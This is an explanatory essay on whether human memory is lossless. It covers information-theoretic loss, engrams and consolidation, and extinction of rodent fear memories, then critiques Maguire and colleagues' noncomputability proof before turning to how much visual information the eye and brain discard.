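# Is Human Memory Lossless? Storage, Recall and Memory Reconsolidation

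## What lossless and lossy mean, and how memory is studied

Memory is the capacity that lets past experience shape what a person or an animal does later. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides it into the usual three stages: encoding, which converts incoming information into a form that can be stored; storage, which keeps it over time; and retrieval, which gets it back. Information can be lost at each stage, and researchers disagree about how much is lost and whether remembering itself damages memories. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *Is Consciousness Computable?*, argued that memory must be "vastly nonlossy", since otherwise repeated retrieval would make memories decay. By contrast, Hardt and Sossin (2020), in *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, describe memory as a fluid-like system in which remembering can permanently alter an established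 memory and the brain may erase content that is no longer useful.

How far these views conflict depends on what "lossy" means, and on which thing has to survive.

### One-to-one and many-to-one

A process is lossless if different inputs always give different outputs. Mathematicians call such a process one-to-one. Each output could have come from only one input, so anyone who knows the rule can work backwards and recover the original exactly. Adding 5 to a number is lossless. Zipping a document is also lossless, because the software shortens the file by storing repeated text more compactly and can later restore every letter.

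A step is lossy if two or more different inputs give the same output. Rounding to the nearest pound turns both £2.90 and £3.10 into £3, so someone who sees only the £3 can't tell which price it came from.

Loss can also be measured. Geiger and Kubin (2013), in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems*, define the loss of a step as the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the input X once the output Y is known, written H(X|Y). For a one-to-one step it is zero. When the input can take only separate values, like whole numbers, it equals H(X) − H(Y), the information going in minus the information coming out. The loss depends on the inputs as well as on the rule that turns them into outputs. Geiger and Kubin also prove that losses along a chain add up: if X becomes Y and Y becomes Z, the loss from X to Z is the loss at the first step plus the loss at the second. Since no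 step has a negative loss, no later step can undo an earlier loss. A later step can use other knowledge to guess what was lost, and the guess may be right, but the record alone is not enough to tell whether it is.

They show that rounding a continuously varying input, such as length or brightness, to whole numbers loses an infinite amount of information, although the output still carries a finite and useful amount. Any store of finite capacity, whether a brain, a notebook or a hard disk, is therefore lossy when measured against the physical world. The claim that memory is lossless is worth arguing about only if memory is measured against some other original.

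### Which original?

Recall could be compared with at least three things: the stimulus, the experience, and what the brain stored. Suppose a witness sees an orange car under a street lamp that makes it look red. The stimulus is an orange car, but the experience is of a red one. The witness's brain might then store only "a reddish car, going fast". A week later the witness says that the car was red.

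Whether a memory has lost anything depends on what it is compared with. The philosopher Sven Bernecker calls a memory true if it matches the event and authentic if it matches the person's experience of the event, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* entry stresses that neither kind of accuracy guarantees the other. The witness's memory is authentic (on the colour, at least) but false. The reverse also happens, because memories gain content as well as lose it. People who see part of a scene often remember a little of what lay beyond the edge of their view, which psychologists call boundary extension. Such a memory departs from the experience but may be true of the scene.

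The third candidate is whatever the brain had already stored before the latest recall. The stored content can differ from the experience, and what comes to mind can differ again from the stored content. This comparison matters to someone who worries that recall wears memories out. Stored content could survive recall unchanged, however much of the experience was lost before it was stored. The witness may have stored almost nothing about the car but kept that little intact through fifty tellings.

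Even for a single event, how lossy memory is depends on which aspect is scored. According to *Statistical Mechanics of Semantic Compression* (2025), memory for the surface form of a text decays much faster over days to months than memory for its meaning. A reader who can retell a story but cannot reproduce a sentence of it has a very lossy memory of the wording and a fairly good one of the plot. Engineers who design lossy compression make the same choice explicitly by writing a distortion function, a rule for how bad each kind of error is. In memory experiments, the scoring sheet serves as the distortion function.

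### Writing, holding, reading, rewriting

Loss can occur at four steps. Writing turns an experience into a stored record. Holding keeps the record while it is not in use, and the record may fade or suffer interference. Reading produces something from the record, and can fail even when the record is intact. Rewriting stores what reading has just produced, either in place of the earlier record or on top of it. Psychology's standard three stages do not treat rewriting as a separate step, but the dispute about recall is mainly about it.

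A simple example shows why the steps need to be considered separately. A store for whole numbers from 0 to 255 might record only which block of 16 each number falls in (0 to 15, 16 to 31 and so on) and, when read, return the middle of that block, rounded up. The number 173 would then come back as 168, as would every other number from 160 to 175. If all 256 numbers are equally likely, a number carries 8 bits and its block only 4, so writing loses half the information.

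Every later reading of the store also gives 168. Rewriting the value after each reading doesn't change it, because 168 falls in the block from 160 to 175 and comes back as 168. In Geiger and Kubin's terms, the rewriting step's only inputs are the sixteen block middles, and it maps each of them to itself. The rule is therefore one-to-one on these inputs and adds nothing to the 4 bits lost the first time.

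Engineers call this property idempotence. *Idempotence and Perceptual Image Compression* (2024) applies the word to image software that produces the same result when it compresses an already compressed picture again. JPEG is good in this respect, but the experiments in *Evaluating Strong Idempotence of Image Codec* (2023) showed that repeated compression at different quality settings is a problem even for formats of that kind. The number store has the same weakness. If 168 is put into a store with blocks of 24, it falls between 168 and 191 and comes back as 180. If 180 is then put into the original store, it comes back as 184. The error has grown from 5 to 11 only because the format changed between writings.

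Now take a store with the opposite fault. It writes 173 exactly, but every rewriting adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3, meaning that about two errors in three are no larger than 3 in either direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rewritings: 3 × √n. After 4 rewritings the typical error is 6. After 25 it is 15. The block store never errs by more than 8, and its typical error of about 4.6 is already the smaller one by the third rewriting. (If the errors all leaned the same way, by 3 each time, the exact store would be out by 75 after 25 rewritings.)

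So loss at writing does not imply further loss at each reading, and perfect writing does not prevent it. Coarse writing can even reduce later loss. Suppose the block store suffers the same random errors but returns to the middle of the block after each one. An error then does no harm unless it exceeds 8, which happens in fewer than one rewriting in a hundred. The chance that 168 stays unchanged through all 25 rewritings is a little over 80%.

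Random error in reading a record is easy to confuse with damage to the record itself. If the record stays at 173 and only the reading has random error, each reading is typically off by 3, from the first to the twenty-fifth, and the average of all 25 is off by only about 0.6. Someone who tells a story differently on two occasions may have a changing record or a constant one that is read with error. Comparing the two tellings is not enough to show that the record is changing, which takes evidence that errors build up with the number of recalls or that a change made at one recall persists into the next.

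### Traces and consolidation

A trace is the lasting physical change in the brain that carries a memory from an experience to its recall. Richard Semon, an early memory theorist, coined the word "engram" for it, and neuroscientists call neurons they have tagged as part of a trace "engram cells". *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* adopts a definition on which engrams are "offline", meaning that they last while the memory is not in use. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, similarly argue that storage is distinct from encoding, consolidation, recall and forgetting, and that much molecular research fails to separate them. Researchers have not settled what a trace consists of. Candidates include the strengths of connections between neurons, molecules inside the cells, and the wiring of whole groups of neurons.

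Consolidation is the process, over hours or longer, by which a new memory trace becomes resistant to disruption. The idea began in psychology. In *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022) write that early behavioural experiments found a new memory was vulnerable to interference for some minutes and then stable. Brain injuries suggested a much slower process. Damage to the medial temporal lobes, especially to the hippocampus, a structure deep within them, could wipe out memories from the previous 3 to 11 years and spare older ones. Researchers therefore proposed two processes. Cellular consolidation is a chain of chemical events at the connections between neurons that ends within hours, and systems consolidation is a reorganisation across brain regions that can take decades. Moscovitch and Gilboa doubt that the slow process ends in a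 fixed trace, and prefer to call it reorganisation.

A stable trace can be inaccurate, as when the witness wrongly consolidates "red car". According to *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation*, the consolidation view still assumed that memories remain a faithful record of the original event. Stability may also be temporary if reconsolidation is real. In this proposed process, a reactivated trace becomes unstable and must stabilise again.

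Retrieval begins with a cue, such as a smell, a question or a passing thought. In the account Moscovitch and Gilboa describe, the hippocampus holds a kind of index to a pattern of activity spread over the cortex, and the cue acts on this index, which sets off the rest of the pattern. A poor cue may therefore fail to bring back a memory even when its trace is intact.

In everyday use, "remembering" mostly refers to episodic memory, which is memory for the events of one's own past. An example is remembering a talk one gave in Budapest, as opposed to knowing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, which is semantic memory. Many psychologists count a memory as episodic only if it comes with a feeling of reliving the event. Researchers cannot check for this feeling in rats, and animal studies have mostly tested simpler kinds of memory.

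### Tone, shock, freezing

In fear conditioning, an experimenter plays a tone to a rat or mouse and gives it a mild electric shock through the floor. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the animal freeze, which Malik, Park and Kim (2023) define in *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* as making no movement except breathing. Researchers measure the animal's memory by how long it spends frozen.

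*Regulation of Fear Extinction in the Basolateral Amygdala by Dopamine D2 Receptors* uses a fairly ordinary protocol. On the first day, the rats heard five tones without a shock to get used to the sound. On the second day, they heard three 30-second tones, each ending with a one-second shock. A day later, in a different chamber, they heard the tone 40 times without a shock. The researchers excluded rats that froze for half the time or less during the first five of these tones, so the results describe animals that had learned well to associate the tone with the shock. The researchers tested the rats 24 hours later with five more tones and no shock.

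Presenting the 40 tones without shock is the extinction procedure. "Extinction" also names the effect, the decline of a learned response when the cue keeps coming without its former outcome. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, an influential theory of learning, this decline is a loss of the memory. The model represents what the animal has learned as a single strength, V. On each trial, V moves a fixed fraction of the way toward a target, which is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not. With a fraction of 0.3, three pairings raise V from 0 to about 0.66, and forty tones alone then lower it to less than a millionth. In the model, an animal that has learned and then undergone extinction ends up in practically the same state as one that never learned, which makes extinction a many-to-one step.

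Animals do not behave as if extinction were unlearning, and *The computational nature of memory modification* describes the rejection of that idea as widely accepted. Extinguished fear of a tone comes back under three conditions that would not make an untrained animal fear it. It can return with time alone (spontaneous recovery), after a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or when the animal hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place (renewal). *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* reports an experiment on spontaneous recovery in which rats went through a 30-minute extinction session and were tested the next day and again 7, 14, 21 or 28 days later. Extinction reduced their freezing only temporarily. Most researchers conclude that extinction creates a new memory, roughly "tone, no shock", which competes with the old one.

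The rule may have exceptions. Malik and colleagues describe work on 18-day-old rats in which females showed all three kinds of relapse and males showed none, and they say extinction may erase the original fear memory in very young males. Relapse shows that some trace of the memory survived, but a lack of relapse is weaker evidence that it was erased, because the rats may not have encountered the right cue.

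That asymmetry affects the whole method, because different states of memory can produce the same behaviour. A rat whose trace has gone, a rat that has an intact trace but fails to retrieve it, and a rat that remembers the shock but has learned that the tone is now safe can all groom instead of freezing. Hardt and Sossin warn that "conditioning" names a procedure and not a kind of memory, and that neuroscientists use behaviour as a proxy for memory. Some prefer the term "threat conditioning", and *Cerebellar control of fear learning via the cerebellar nuclei* also suggests that it may be the better name. The rat also has to retain little more than "if the tone, then a shock soon", so freezing can show whether that association still governs behaviour, but it is poorly suited to showing whether a rich memory of a day, a face or a conversation has lost its details.

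## The argument that the brain must integrate information without loss

The idea that a lossy memory would wear out with use comes from a 2014 paper by Maguire and colleagues, who set out to improve a measure of consciousness proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. They proved that no computer program can combine information completely while losing none of it. They concluded that either consciousness is less unified than it seems or no program can model what the brain does.

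The proof is sound and takes only a few lines. The problem is applying it to the brain, a step that depends largely on one sentence about memory.

### Chocolate and lavender

Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it generates information as a whole beyond what its parts generate on their own. Maguire, Mulhall and colleagues (2015), in *Compressionism*, retell Tononi's example of a digital camera with a million light detectors, each of which registers only light or dark. The sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, enough to respond differently to every frame of every film ever made. But the detectors don't affect one another. If someone cut the sensor into a million pieces, each piece would work as before, so on Tononi's theory the camera is not conscious.

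The 2014 paper moves the example to a factory that makes scented candles. An electronic detector that only tells chocolate from lavender generates one bit of information when it identifies a smell. A person who can distinguish 10,000 smells generates log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The factory then buys a detector that can distinguish a million smells, which generates about 19.9 bits, more than the person. But this detector looks up each smell in a database, and it would respond to chocolate in the same way if someone deleted the other 999,999 entries. Its record of having detected chocolate yesterday is just as isolated, and an engineer could erase it by changing one variable.

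Maguire and colleagues think that when a person, Amy, smells chocolate, the smell becomes entangled with the rest of her memories, so a neurosurgeon could hardly remove it without affecting them.

This shifts the discussion from how much information a whole generates beyond its parts, which is the subject of Tononi's theory, to how hard a record is to edit, which is the neurosurgeon's problem. A system can integrate a lot of information and still be easy to edit, and the paper's standard example of integration is such a system.

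### Two bits in, one bit out

The example is the XOR gate, a basic component of computer circuits. It takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the inputs are random, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the output, so all the information about the output comes from the two inputs jointly. Virgil Griffith, one of the paper's four authors, calls such information "synergy".

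Maguire and colleagues treat one input as a stimulus, the other as the brain's existing state, and the output as its new state. Suppose the old state is 10110010 and the stimulus is 01101100. Combining them with XOR gives 11011110. Someone who has only this new state knows nothing about the old one, because each of the 256 possible old states would have led to it given the right stimulus. A brain that worked like this would lose everything it knew at the first random stimulus.

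Yet the result is easy to edit, even though the gate is a perfect case of synergy. If the first bit of the stimulus had been different, the new state would have differed only in its first bit, so a neurosurgeon could make the edit by flipping that bit.

The authors object to the gate because it loses information. They accept that the brain may discard irrelevant sensory details, but they think it should not "hemorrhage meaningful content". They cite no experiment for their sentence about "vastly nonlossy" memory and repeated retrieval.

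The sentence doesn't hold up as a claim about reading, because the store that kept only blocks of 16 was lossy, yet retrieval never degraded it. Experiments would have to determine whether retrieval degrades records in brains.

The gate illustrates a different danger, that new experiences overwrite old ones. That danger is real, but no choice of function removes it. An eight-bit memory and an eight-bit stimulus can occur in 65,536 combinations, but eight bits of storage have only 256 states, so many combinations must end in the same state. A lossless brain would have to use more storage with every stimulus that contained anything new. A brain of fixed capacity can delay the loss by starting with spare capacity, or it can discard most of a stimulus before storing it, which the authors allow. But it can't integrate everything for a lifetime without loss.

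### Shortest programs

The argument for lossless integration draws on data compression and on a measure of information that Andrey Kolmogorov and others developed in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written C(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern that would let a much shorter program print them. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, however long the string.

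C(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. If y helps a lot, C(x|y) is small. The information that y carries about x is C(x) − C(x|y), the amount by which y shortens the program.

No program can work out C(x) for every x. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) explain in *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression* that some of the short programs that might print x run for ever, and there is no general method for telling these from programs that are merely slow. So one can keep finding shorter descriptions of a file without ever being sure that the latest is the shortest.

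With this measure, the 2014 paper proves that integration equals compression for a lossless function of independent inputs. It borrows a scheme that divides the information that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, carry about an output y into four portions. R is what both inputs carry redundantly, U₁ and U₂ are what only one of them carries, and S is the synergy, which only the two together carry. The portions must satisfy three equations:

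- R + U₁ = the information x₁ carries about y
- R + U₂ = the information x₂ carries about y
- R + U₁ + U₂ + S = the information both carry about y

Subtracting the first two equations from the third leaves S − R. Take two unrelated random strings of 100 bits each. If y is a lossless combination of them, it shares 200 bits with the pair and 100 with each string, so S − R = 200 − 100 − 100 = 0. Synergy then equals redundancy, which the authors identify with the compression that y achieves. If the inputs to a lossless combination have information in common, S is smaller than R by the amount they share. For XOR of the two unrelated strings, S − R = 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 bits.

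This result is weaker than "integration equals compression" suggests. The three equations have four unknowns and allow S = R = 0, as well as any other value of R up to 100, so the theorem doesn't show that a lossless function integrates anything. "Compression" here also can't mean a shorter record, because two unrelated random strings of 100 bits have no common pattern, and no lossless function can reliably fit them into fewer than 200 bits.

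The paper still needs a way to calculate synergy, and it tries the most natural formula. This adds the bits needed to get the output from x₁ alone to the bits needed to get it from x₂ alone. It then subtracts the bits needed when both inputs are available and the length of a single program that can produce the output from whichever input it receives.

They tested this formula on a function that just writes the two strings one after the other, which nobody would call integration. Each of the first two terms is 100, and the third is practically zero. The last term is also 100, even though the program must be ready to supply either missing string. It can store the XOR of the two strings, which turns x₁ into x₂ and x₂ into x₁, and if one string starts with 0 and the other with 1, it can also tell which goes first. If the program had to store both strings, the last term would be 200 and the synergy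 would be zero. Instead, the formula gives this function 100 bits of synergy, half the length of the output, so they dropped it.

### Edit distance and the proof

Maguire and colleagues propose instead to measure integration by how hard it is to edit one piece of the information, which returns to the example of the neurosurgeon. If a Wikipedia page is compressed as far as possible, no particular group of bits stands for its first word, so an editor would have to understand the whole compression scheme to change that word.

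Let m be the function that turns an experience z into a stored record m(z). The edit distance of m at z compares this record with the records of very similar experiences:

edit distance = the smallest value of C(m(z)|m(z′)) / C(m(z)), over all z′ ≠ z with C(z|z′) ≤ log|z|

Here |z| is the length of z, and the condition on the right defines which strings count as similar. If z is 1,000 bits long, log₂ 1,000 is about 10, and specifying which one of the 1,000 bits to flip takes roughly 10 bits. If m simply copies z, producing the record of z from the record of z′ takes only those few bits, so the ratio is at most about 0.01. If the record of z′ doesn't help at all, the ratio is 1.

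A function is "integrating", in the 2014 definition, if it is one-to-one and if, for any two different inputs z and z′,

C(m(z′)|m(z)) ≥ C(m(z′)) − C(z′|z).

The left side is the information needed to produce the second record from the first. The right side is the information needed to produce the second record from nothing, minus the information needed to turn the first experience into the second. So if the experiences are almost the same, having one record must hardly reduce the information needed to produce the other.

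No computable function can meet this condition, and the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a program computes m and that m is integrating. Let z be a random string of a million bits, and let z′ be the same string with its first bit flipped. A second program can then turn the record of z into the record of z′ as follows:

1. Go through all possible strings, applying m to each, until one of them gives the record m(z). Because m is one-to-one, that string must be z.
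2. Flip the first bit, which gives z′.
3. Apply m to z′.

This program contains the program for m and a few extra instructions. Suppose it is 10,000 bits long. Since z′ is as random as z and m is lossless, the record of z′ has a complexity of about a million bits. If m were integrating, then by definition any program that produces this record from the record of z would have to be nearly a million bits long. This program is only 10,000 bits long, so m is not integrating. If the program for m is longer, a longer z gives the same contradiction.

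The 2016 paper renames the measure "edit difficulty" and changes the definition. A function now counts as integrating if its edit difficulty stays above some fixed level, however low, for every input. At a level of one per cent, a record with a complexity of a billion bits must take at least 10 million bits to produce from any similar record. A program of fixed length falls below any such level once the records are complex enough, so the paper concludes that no computable function can integrate information "to even the slightest degree".

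The new proof also covers programs that run forever on some inputs. A search that tries strings one at a time could get stuck on such an input, so the 2016 search follows the order in which the program finishes on its inputs. At the step where the older proof flipped a bit, the new one moves to another input on which the program has finished.

The choice at the end of the paper has also changed. In 2014 it was between giving up unified consciousness and giving up computer models of the brain. In 2016 the second option is giving up the belief that our language is strong enough to describe consciousness objectively.

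### What the theorem leaves out

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, regardless of how long it runs. The search in the proof can be written as a short program, but for a string of only 300 bits it may have to try about 2 × 10^90 candidates.

Suppose a diarist encrypts a diary with a secure modern cipher and a 256-bit key, set up so that changing one letter of the diary changes the whole encrypted file. A thief without the key who wanted to alter one entry would have about 10^77 keys to try, which would take more than 10^51 years at a billion billion keys a second. In the theorem, however, the key counts as only 256 more bits of program, so the edit distance for a long diary is close to zero and the cipher is not integrating. Amy's neurosurgeon is in the same position as the thief. The fact that nobody can edit a record in practice is therefore not evidence that the process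 behind it is noncomputable.

The proof also requires inputs of unlimited length. For strings up to any fixed length, a computer could use a table that gives each string a random code, so that similar strings have unrelated codes. The proof doesn't cover this case because the program would have to contain the table, which is far longer than any of the strings. A person has a finite number of experiences in a lifetime, and a finite table could in principle cover them. In *[LINK] Sentient Robots Not Possible According To Math Proof*, an early discussion of the paper on the internet forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that the researchers had "basically tried to model an infinite memory system". I think this is the right objection to raise first.

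Maguire, Moser and Maguire later published a related result in *Are people smarter than machines?* (2020), which describes an observer who questions a sealed box and must decide, after finitely many answers, which function it computes. Whatever the observer decides, another box could give the same answers but differ on a question the observer never asked. So a computable process can imitate a noncomputable one throughout any finite conversation. Therefore, no series of memory tests, however long, could show that a person's brain integrates information in the noncomputable sense.

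The theorem also applies only to one-to-one functions. Its proof uses a search to recover the one input that could have produced the record, and with a many-to-one function that search may stop at the wrong input. Suppose the stimulus is one whole number, the earlier state of the brain is another, and the record is their product. If the record is 24, the numbers may have been 4 and 6, or 3 and 8. Raising the stimulus by one would make the record 30 in the first case and 32 in the second, and nobody who has only the 24 can tell which is right. A pocket calculator can produce this record, but a neurosurgeon could not make that edit, because the information it requires is gone.

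A very small loss would make little difference. If at most eight inputs share each output, three extra bits are enough to identify the right one, so the edit still needs little information. A computable process has to lose a lot before editing its records this way requires much more. The argument therefore depends on whether brains lose a lot, which the 2014 paper addresses with its sentence about retrieval. Another LessWrong commenter objected that being good at storing information is far from never losing any. The word "vastly" in the paper's sentence implies some loss, but the definition of an integrating function allows none.

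Complete integration also fits badly with the effects of brain injury. According to the paper, damage to the first bit of a file compressed to the limit leaves an even chance of getting everything right or everything wrong. But damage to the medial temporal lobes can erase some years of a person's memories and spare older ones. On the discussion site Hubski, the commenter teamramonycajal raised the case of H.M., who could form hardly any new lasting memories of events after brain surgery, and wondered what Tononi would make of it.

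Maguire and colleagues accept that scientists can decode some brain processes. Researchers have reconstructed watchable films of what a cat was seeing from electrodes in its thalamus, a relay station between the eyes and the cortex. Others have predicted from brain activity whether a person would move the left or the right hand, several seconds before the person was aware of deciding. Maguire and colleagues place these processes before or after integration, in a scheme they call "scramble in, scramble out". But any process that scientists manage to decode can be assigned to one of these two stages, so the scheme yields few predictions about integration itself.

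### Irreversible for whom?

Amy's brain obeys the laws of physics, and the 2014 paper acknowledges that lossless changes in it should in theory be reversible. To deny this, the authors say, would suggest "a form of magic". They respond by making irreversibility relative to the observer. People call a system conscious when they can't break its behaviour down into independent parts, and this may reflect their own limits rather than a special property of the system. The authors borrow a comparison from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks that the relation between mind and body may be beyond human understanding, as quantum mechanics is beyond a zebra's. *Compressionism* similarly describes consciousness as a heuristic that people adopt to model a system's behaviour, and the 2016 paper refers to compression that is irreversible "in practice".

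This reply makes the position compatible with physics but gives up the theorem, because whether a function is computable does not depend on who is looking at it. A popular write-up that teamramonycajal quotes makes this criticism, calling the reply "something of a card trick". If practical difficulty is enough, a computer can integrate information too, as the encrypted diary does. Yet Phil Maguire told IBTimes UK that nobody could build a computer whose integrated information was impossible to edit, a claim that requires the impossibility to be absolute, not just practical.

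In 2016 the authors also answered the objection that people forget. They conceded that people remember the gist of a text better than its wording, and that knowing what to forget is part of intelligence. But they argued that a lossy file is in effect a signal with the noise removed, and that telling the noise from the signal requires lossless compression, because only a system that has found the patterns in its data can identify what is safe to discard.

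Good forgetting plausibly does need a good model of what matters, but cruder forgetting doesn't. A program that rounds prices to the nearest pound finds no patterns in them. More importantly, the theorem is about the record that results, however the brain chooses what to discard. Once the noise has gone, many different experiences lead to the same record, so the function from experience to record is no longer one-to-one. The reply may succeed in its aim of defending compression as an account of intelligence, but it doesn't show that memory is lossless.

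The 2016 paper is more open about what would count against its argument. It mentions experiments in which researchers planted or weakened fear memories in mice, and says the important question is how specific such editing can become. Its test case is whether someone could change a person's memory of a toothbrush's colour without affecting the rest of that person's knowledge. If memories could be edited that precisely, the paper says, the human mind would be no different from the smell detector, and people could no longer trust their own memories. That result would be unwelcome, but that is no reason to think it false.

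Other critics attacked the starting point, Tononi's theory of consciousness. Tononi accepts that his measure, Φ, assigns a small amount of consciousness to thermostats and light detectors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, argues that the theory also needs Φ to be large only for systems that seem conscious, but that Φ can be large for systems that don't. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) likewise concludes that the theory fails to quantify consciousness. Maguire and colleagues used their own measure instead of Φ, so these objections don't apply directly to their argument, but they do weaken the assumption that a measure of integration is a measure of consciousness.

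### Arguing from a mind that can't run backwards

Maguire and colleagues cite an older argument with a similar conclusion. In 1997 the philosophers Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen argued that cognition is not computation because computation is reversible and cognition is not. They supported the first premise with theorems about computability and the second with introspection and physics. They also assumed that people are physical things whose mental histories are physical processes, so the argument does not depend on a soul.

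Bringsjord and Zenzen start from a mind that can't run backwards, while Maguire and colleagues start from a memory that loses nothing. Each state of such a memory could have come from only one earlier combination of state and stimulus, so the process is reversible in principle. Maguire and colleagues reach irreversibility only by adding the requirement that the memory's records be impossible to edit. Someone who accepts Bringsjord and Zenzen's second premise because people forget has a reason to reject the losslessness that Maguire and colleagues need.

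The weak point in the 1997 argument is the word "reversible". An XOR gate, a basic computing component, is not reversible, because its output doesn't determine its inputs. However, every computation that finishes has a reversible version. The physicist Charles Bennett (1982) describes how to make one by keeping a history file of the steps, and *Reversible Computation* gives Bennett's proof for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For the XOR gate, keeping one of the inputs with the output is enough. But if "computation is reversible" means only that a reversible version exists, the second premise must say that no reversible version of cognition could exist, and introspection can't establish that.

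Bringsjord was also due to write the "no" side of a planned debate book on whether AI will succeed. The draft of the "yes" side, *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of cognition is noncomputable, and that no such argument has been as widely accepted as the classic noncomputability proofs.

Bennett also says ordinary computing is irreversible because it erases one record to make room for the next. When people introspect, they usually can't retrace how they came to a thought. A brain that erased its intermediate steps would have this limitation, as would a computer that did the same.

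## What the brain discards before it stores

Maguire and colleagues accept that the brain discards some sensory detail, and object only to the loss of meaningful content. How much the brain discards, and when, can be partly worked out by counting. Some of the loss happens in the eye, before anything that could count as remembering, and colour vision is the clearest example.

### Two yellows

A full description of the light from a lemon would list its energy at every wavelength. Measuring it every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, roughly the visible range, gives 31 numbers. The eye's colour detectors, the cones, come in three types, which respond best to short, medium or long wavelengths. A cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs, whatever the wavelength of that light. If a cone absorbs a tenth of the green light that reaches it and a twentieth of the red, 100 units of green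 and 200 units of red produce the same response. The three types of cone therefore reduce the 31 numbers to three, and countless different spectra produce the same three numbers.

Metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. Pure yellow light at 589 nanometres looks identical to a suitable mixture of green light at 545 and red light at 670. A phone screen has no yellow light source, so it relies on this effect and shows a lemon by mixing red and green. People who lack the long-wavelength or the medium-wavelength cones accept any proportion of red to green as a match for the yellow once they have adjusted the yellow's brightness, so they confuse lights that most people can tell apart.

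The brain cannot recover information the eye has discarded, so it cannot distinguish two light spectra that produced the same three cone responses. Someone who recognises a lemon may guess its spectrum fairly well, but only from knowing about lemons.

Learning can also make different stimuli harder to tell apart. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews studies of infants, who at six months can distinguish speech sounds that their own language doesn't, but lose most of that ability by twelve months. Tested on the same sounds, Japanese infants get worse at telling English "r" from "l" between about seven and eleven months, while American infants get better.

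People rarely notice how little they take in. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point out that the eye's resolution drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, although the whole scene feels sharp and colourful. Readers can check this by fixing their eyes on one letter and counting how many others they can make out on either side. The scene feels detailed because people see detail wherever they look.

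None of this refutes the claim by Maguire and colleagues, since people can't forget a difference between two yellows if they never saw that difference. The claim is doubtful only if the brain also loses much of what people did see.

### From a billion bits to ten

Zheng and Meister estimate that a human cone can transmit about 270 bits a second. The 6 million cones in one eye can therefore transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The signal leaves the eye through the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Strong stimuli can drive these fibres at an average of 50 impulses a second, and an impulse carries about 2 bits, so the nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second.

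Measurements give a lower figure. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) placed guinea pig retina on a grid of electrodes and showed it films of natural scenes, repeating each film 60 to 100 times. To find how much a cell was transmitting about the film, they subtracted the variation in its response between showings from the total variation. The average for each cell type was between 6 and 13 bits a second, or about 875,000 bits a second for the 100,000 fibres of the guinea pig's optic nerve. The human optic nerve has ten times as many fibres and would carry roughly 10 million. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives only 1 million, of which 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eye arrive.

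The published figures for the optic nerve differ by a factor of 100. Much of the gap comes from the firing rate, because the cells that Koch and colleagues recorded averaged only 3 to 8 impulses a second, not 50. Their total also treats each cell's signal as independent, but neighbouring cells partly repeat one another, so the true total is probably lower.

A fall in the bit rate doesn't prove that information was lost. Neighbouring cones usually receive similar light, and the retina could in principle remove this repetition without losing anything, as zipping a document does. The blurring away from the centre of gaze does lose information, but the amount can't be calculated from the difference between two capacities.

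The rate falls much further between the nerve and behaviour. Zheng and Meister surveyed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people act on about 10 bits a second. An expert typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study one, which is 11.8 bits a second. Estimates for other tasks range from about 5 bits a second in simple choice experiments to 30–50 for recognising objects.

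*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key to press but not how hard to press it. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that this leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which in their view engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including it would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories.

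A person might still store far more than they act on. Memory contests test this more directly, since competitors try to store as much as they can. One record holder studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of 4.9 bits a second. Another memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, at 17.7 bits a second. But these are trained specialists deliberately memorising meaningless material, while most memories are meaningful and form without deliberate effort.

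### 2,500 objects in an afternoon

Ordinary people do better with pictures. In a well-known experiment from the 1970s, people saw 10,000 pictures and could later pick the one they had seen from a pair 83% of the time. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* notes that the two pictures in a pair were rather dissimilar, so remembering a short description such as "a wedding" may have been enough to choose correctly.

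Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) made the choice harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*. They showed 14 people photographs of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours, then asked them to choose between a photograph they had seen and a new one. Participants were right 92.5% of the time when the new photograph showed an object from a category they hadn't studied, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. They didn't know in advance which details would matter, so they must have stored many.

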